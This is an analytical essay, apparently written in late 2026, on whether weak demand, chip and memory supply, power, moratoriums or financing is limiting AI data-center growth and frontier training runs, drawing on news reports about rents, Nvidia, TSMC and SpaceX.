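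The evidence of weak demand is better for smaller customers. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, according to NOWnews. The participants weren't a random sample, but some sellers were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had already agreed to rent. UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？* (2026) describes a well-known start-up that was reselling spare capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month.

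UDN also relays a December 3 TechCrunch article with evidence on both sides. Three price indexes had stayed fairly stable, which suggests that some companies had rented too much while others still wanted more. But spending on AI, as measured by OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp, had stalled, partly because customers did not increase their use enough to offset falling prices. OpenAI's flat revenue since September fits this.

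SemiAnalysis says the November fall does not reflect weaker demand, according to Investing.com's *Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig*. That is plausible for the largest customers, but for small ones the resales and stalled spending are hard to explain without some weakness in demand.

### Chips and memory

Nvidia's latest results suggest that it can sell everything it makes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data center products. Other customers, including neoclouds, bought $47.5 billion, up 18% from the previous quarter.

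However, that quarter ended on October 25, less than two weeks into the sell-off, and most customers had ordered their chips long before. In a more recent forecast, Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the current quarter, or 12% more, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). But the current quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4%. Companies tend to forecast cautiously, and Nvidia may well do better. If it doesn't, growth will have slowed sharply, and it won't be clear from the forecast alone whether demand or chip production is the limit.

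The supply of new chips still looks tight further up the chain. Chipmakers join processors and fast memory in a single package, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does much of this work with a method called CoWoS. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on October 15 that demand for CoWoS still exceeded supply, although the company was adding a lot of capacity every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 20%, and that chipmaking equipment that used to take three to six months to deliver was taking as long as eight.

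TSMC is also spending its own money on the assumption that the shortage will last. Its revenue rose 50% in the third quarter, and it forecast growth of as much as 61% for the fourth, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. By July it needed 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first planned. Industry estimates put its CoWoS packaging capacity at 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. If TSMC meets that target, capacity will more than double in a year, and packaging will be much less likely to be the limit.

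The clearest evidence on memory is Nvidia's supply commitments, which grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. Buyers commit for years when they fear they won't be able to get the product later. But Nvidia based these contracts on the sales it expects, so if its customers can't raise money in 2028, it will have bought too much.

Factories are still short of capacity for the next generation of chips, but buyers can get the current generation more easily than in the spring. NOWnews reports that several server suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stocks. Some of those servers may be for sale because the original buyers lacked power or money.

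### Power, buildings and moratoriums

Power still delays many projects. Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned data center capacity to start on schedule, and some US projects face delays of up to seven years for a grid connection, according to CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center*. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that slow construction will delay nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 beyond the planned year.

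Amazon may now have the same problem as Nadella's Microsoft. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX cerca GPU NVIDIA GB300 per Grok* reports that Amazon bought about €4.3 billion of GB300 racks in October but can't use them yet because it lacks the equipment to power them. If that is right, Amazon is short of power while smaller companies are reselling chips they don't need.

A moratorium is a temporary legal pause, usually on new permit applications. In November, Goldman Sachs estimated that moratoriums could affect 45% of planned US capacity, much of it in Texas, UA.News reports. The amount that moratoriums actually delay is far smaller.

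SemiAnalysis checked the restrictions against individual projects in the autumn. About 21 GW of planned data centers were in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW (11%), were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Most of the others already had their permits or would not need them until the moratorium ended. If the same 11% applied to Goldman's 45%, moratoriums would delay about 5% of planned US capacity.

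SemiAnalysis left out Texas's statewide pause, which began in September. Texas lifted it on November 17, but the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new one from January. Rystad Energy thinks a new pause would delay about 3 GW if it lasted until September 2027, and more than 10 GW if pauses continued for another year. Rystad expects companies to add 121 GW in the United States between 2027 and 2030. The longer pause would delay only about 8% of that, and most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030.

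In October, before the elections, Goldman raised its estimate of US data center capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 GW, to 64 GW, and cut its estimate for the end of 2027 by 5 GW, to 90 GW, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*. Goldman called the outlook largely unchanged, which is fair for total capacity. But the two changes together mean that it expected builders to add 26 GW during 2027 instead of 36 GW, partly because some of the capacity would open early.

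A more lasting effect of the power shortage is that projects need more money. From January, large customers in Virginia will have to commit to buying power for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a gigawatt campus, that is as much as $1.5 billion before any computers arrive. A hyperscaler can easily afford this, but a small developer may have to drop the project, and it would then be unclear whether power or money had stopped it.

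### Money

The signs of a financing limit worsened the most in these months. Spreads widened much more for data center projects and CoreWeave than for the largest technology companies, and several borrowers and share sellers raised less than they wanted. But there is no long list of sites that have power, permits and a strong tenant and still can't get a loan. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of US computing capacity to open in 2027. Of that, 22 GW is already under construction, and most of the other 16 GW has financing and is in site preparation.

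Suppliers have increased some kinds of support and reduced others. Nvidia's commitments for cloud services and data center leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the third quarter, according to Hardwareluxx. But Waters reports that Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neocloud finding financing and installing the equipment. The two categories may overlap. A conditional commitment can help persuade a hesitant lender, but it can't substitute for a loan if lenders refuse.

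Power and construction look like the main limits on US capacity due in 2027, because most of that capacity is funded. Money is much more likely to be the limit for 2028, because the projects due to open then are looking for loans now. Demand has softened among small customers, and a few more months of falling long-term rents would be good evidence that weak demand had become the main problem. Under the rule for separating money from demand, money looked scarce in October, when rents were high and lenders were nervous, but November was more ambiguous.

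### How the signs can mislead

Different companies can run into different limits at the same time, so an average across them would not show what limits each one. In late 2026, Amazon was reportedly short of power, and CoreWeave had to avoid the unsecured bond market. Chinese developers had the money but were short of chips. Buyers in China were paying about $3 million for an eight-chip B300 server that costs between $770,000 and $1.2 million in the United States.

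The limit also changes over time, so a sign that was reliable in 2025 can be out of date by 2027. In *Look for Air Pockets, Not Bubbles*, Palazzolo and Brigham describe how the main limit on AI shifted from the models' abilities to chip production and then to power. They expect temporary shortfalls whenever one part of the industry gets ahead of the others.

A shortage of one input can also look like a shortage of another. Reuters reports that S&P cut its rating on Edged Compute's secured bonds from BB+ to BB when late power lines delayed the company's Chicago site. Until the site opens, the company has to pay interest without collecting rent. At 7.5%, the interest is $75 million a year for each $1 billion of debt.

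Power limits the Chicago site, because another loan would not finish the transmission lines any sooner. Someone who looked only at the lower bond rating would wrongly conclude that money was scarce. The downgrade could still cause a shortage of money later, if lenders charge Edged Compute more for its next project or start to distrust other builders that are waiting for power lines.

Measures of rent differ even for the same chip. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 in recorded transactions with neoclouds, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sellers can give discounts without changing the advertised price. In April, Broadband Breakfast reported that the price of Nvidia computing time had risen about 48% in recent months, but Ornn's figures show that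 most rents fell in the first quarter. Contract prices and hourly prices can diverge for months. Most of the data also come from neoclouds, although hyperscalers buy more of the chips.

Rents for old chips are a particularly poor measure of demand. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* explains that many older data center halls can supply about 20 kilowatts to each rack, while a rack of Nvidia's recent chips needs 120 to 140. Owners can't install the new chips in these halls without rebuilding them, so the old chips stay in use. High rents for old chips such as the A100 may therefore partly reflect a shortage of modern buildings.

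Public statements are the weakest evidence, because almost everyone who comments on the market has a financial interest in it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the world has built far too little computing infrastructure, while his company is trying to raise money to rent more of it. On October 20, Musk told investors that hyperscalers and dozens of smaller companies were "hounding" SpaceX for capacity, but SpaceX cut its prices five weeks later. SpaceX plans to spend $390 billion on computing in 2027, according to IT之家, and needs customers and lenders to believe that rents won't fall.

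Statements are more useful when the speaker would lose money by being wrong. TSMC didn't want to build factories for chips that nobody could install, so it sent staff to the United States to see how far the cloud companies had got with their data centers and power supply. Wei said the results were very positive. However, TSMC was asking customers who want more chips and so have a reason to sound well prepared.

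### Which signs come first

Bond spreads are the earliest sign, reacting within hours, but also the noisiest. Failed loans and share sales and changes in multiyear rents take weeks to show up, but they are better evidence because they reflect what someone was willing to sign. New leases and equipment orders come next.

Construction starts follow financing by several months. Nvidia's revenue is an even slower measure of demand because it reflects earlier orders. Capacity in operation changes last. If lenders did become more cautious in October 2026, Nvidia could still report record sales well into 2027 while fewer builders were starting the sites that would open in 2028.

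Capacity under contract can mislead in the same way. In August, CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 GW of power but only 1.5 GW in operation. A gap like that is normal for a fast-growing company. If it stays wide for another year, something is preventing CoreWeave from finishing its sites, and the signs in the table would help identify what.

### Signs that training runs are affected

All of these signs describe the market as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Rents could therefore fall, and dozens of neoclouds could fail, without shrinking the largest training run. A developer in financial trouble could also cancel a large run while rents were still high.

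Rents for very large, well-connected clusters are the closest market sign, because few customers need such clusters for anything except training. Musk said these rents were rising but gave no figures. A price index for clusters of 50,000 chips or more would be far more useful than his account, but so few companies rent them that a single contract could move the index.

How developers use their own clusters is better evidence. The strongest sign of a money shortage would be a developer renting out machines it had built for training. SpaceX has done this, and computing leases now bring in more than half of its revenue, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. In August Musk renamed an engineering team's group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". But xAI had reportedly used less than half of Colossus's capacity the year before, so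 the leases put idle machines to use as well as taking some away from Grok. A shortage of money was probably not the main reason for the leases.

In early December, by contrast, Musk asked other companies to rent GB300s to SpaceX for running Grok, so that all the capacity at Colossus 2 that SpaceX had not rented out could go to training. He wanted only chips that were already online. If SpaceX follows through, it will be paying for outside capacity so that it can train a larger model, which a company short of money would be unlikely to do.

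Smaller resales are harder to interpret. One broker told The Information that he had always expected AI companies to rent out their clusters between training runs. A resale lasting a few months may mean only that a run has finished. A developer that gives up a large cluster for several years without replacing it with newer chips has probably scaled back its training plans.

Developers' financial accounts would be the most direct evidence. Anthropic, now a public company, will have to publish results every quarter. If its spending on research and training fell while its spending on serving customers kept growing, it would be putting revenue ahead of new models. The size of finished models would confirm a cutback, but only long afterwards, because large runs take months and developers rarely disclose how big their models are. A smaller model wouldn't by itself show that money was the limit,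 since developers have also delayed or shrunk runs for other reasons.
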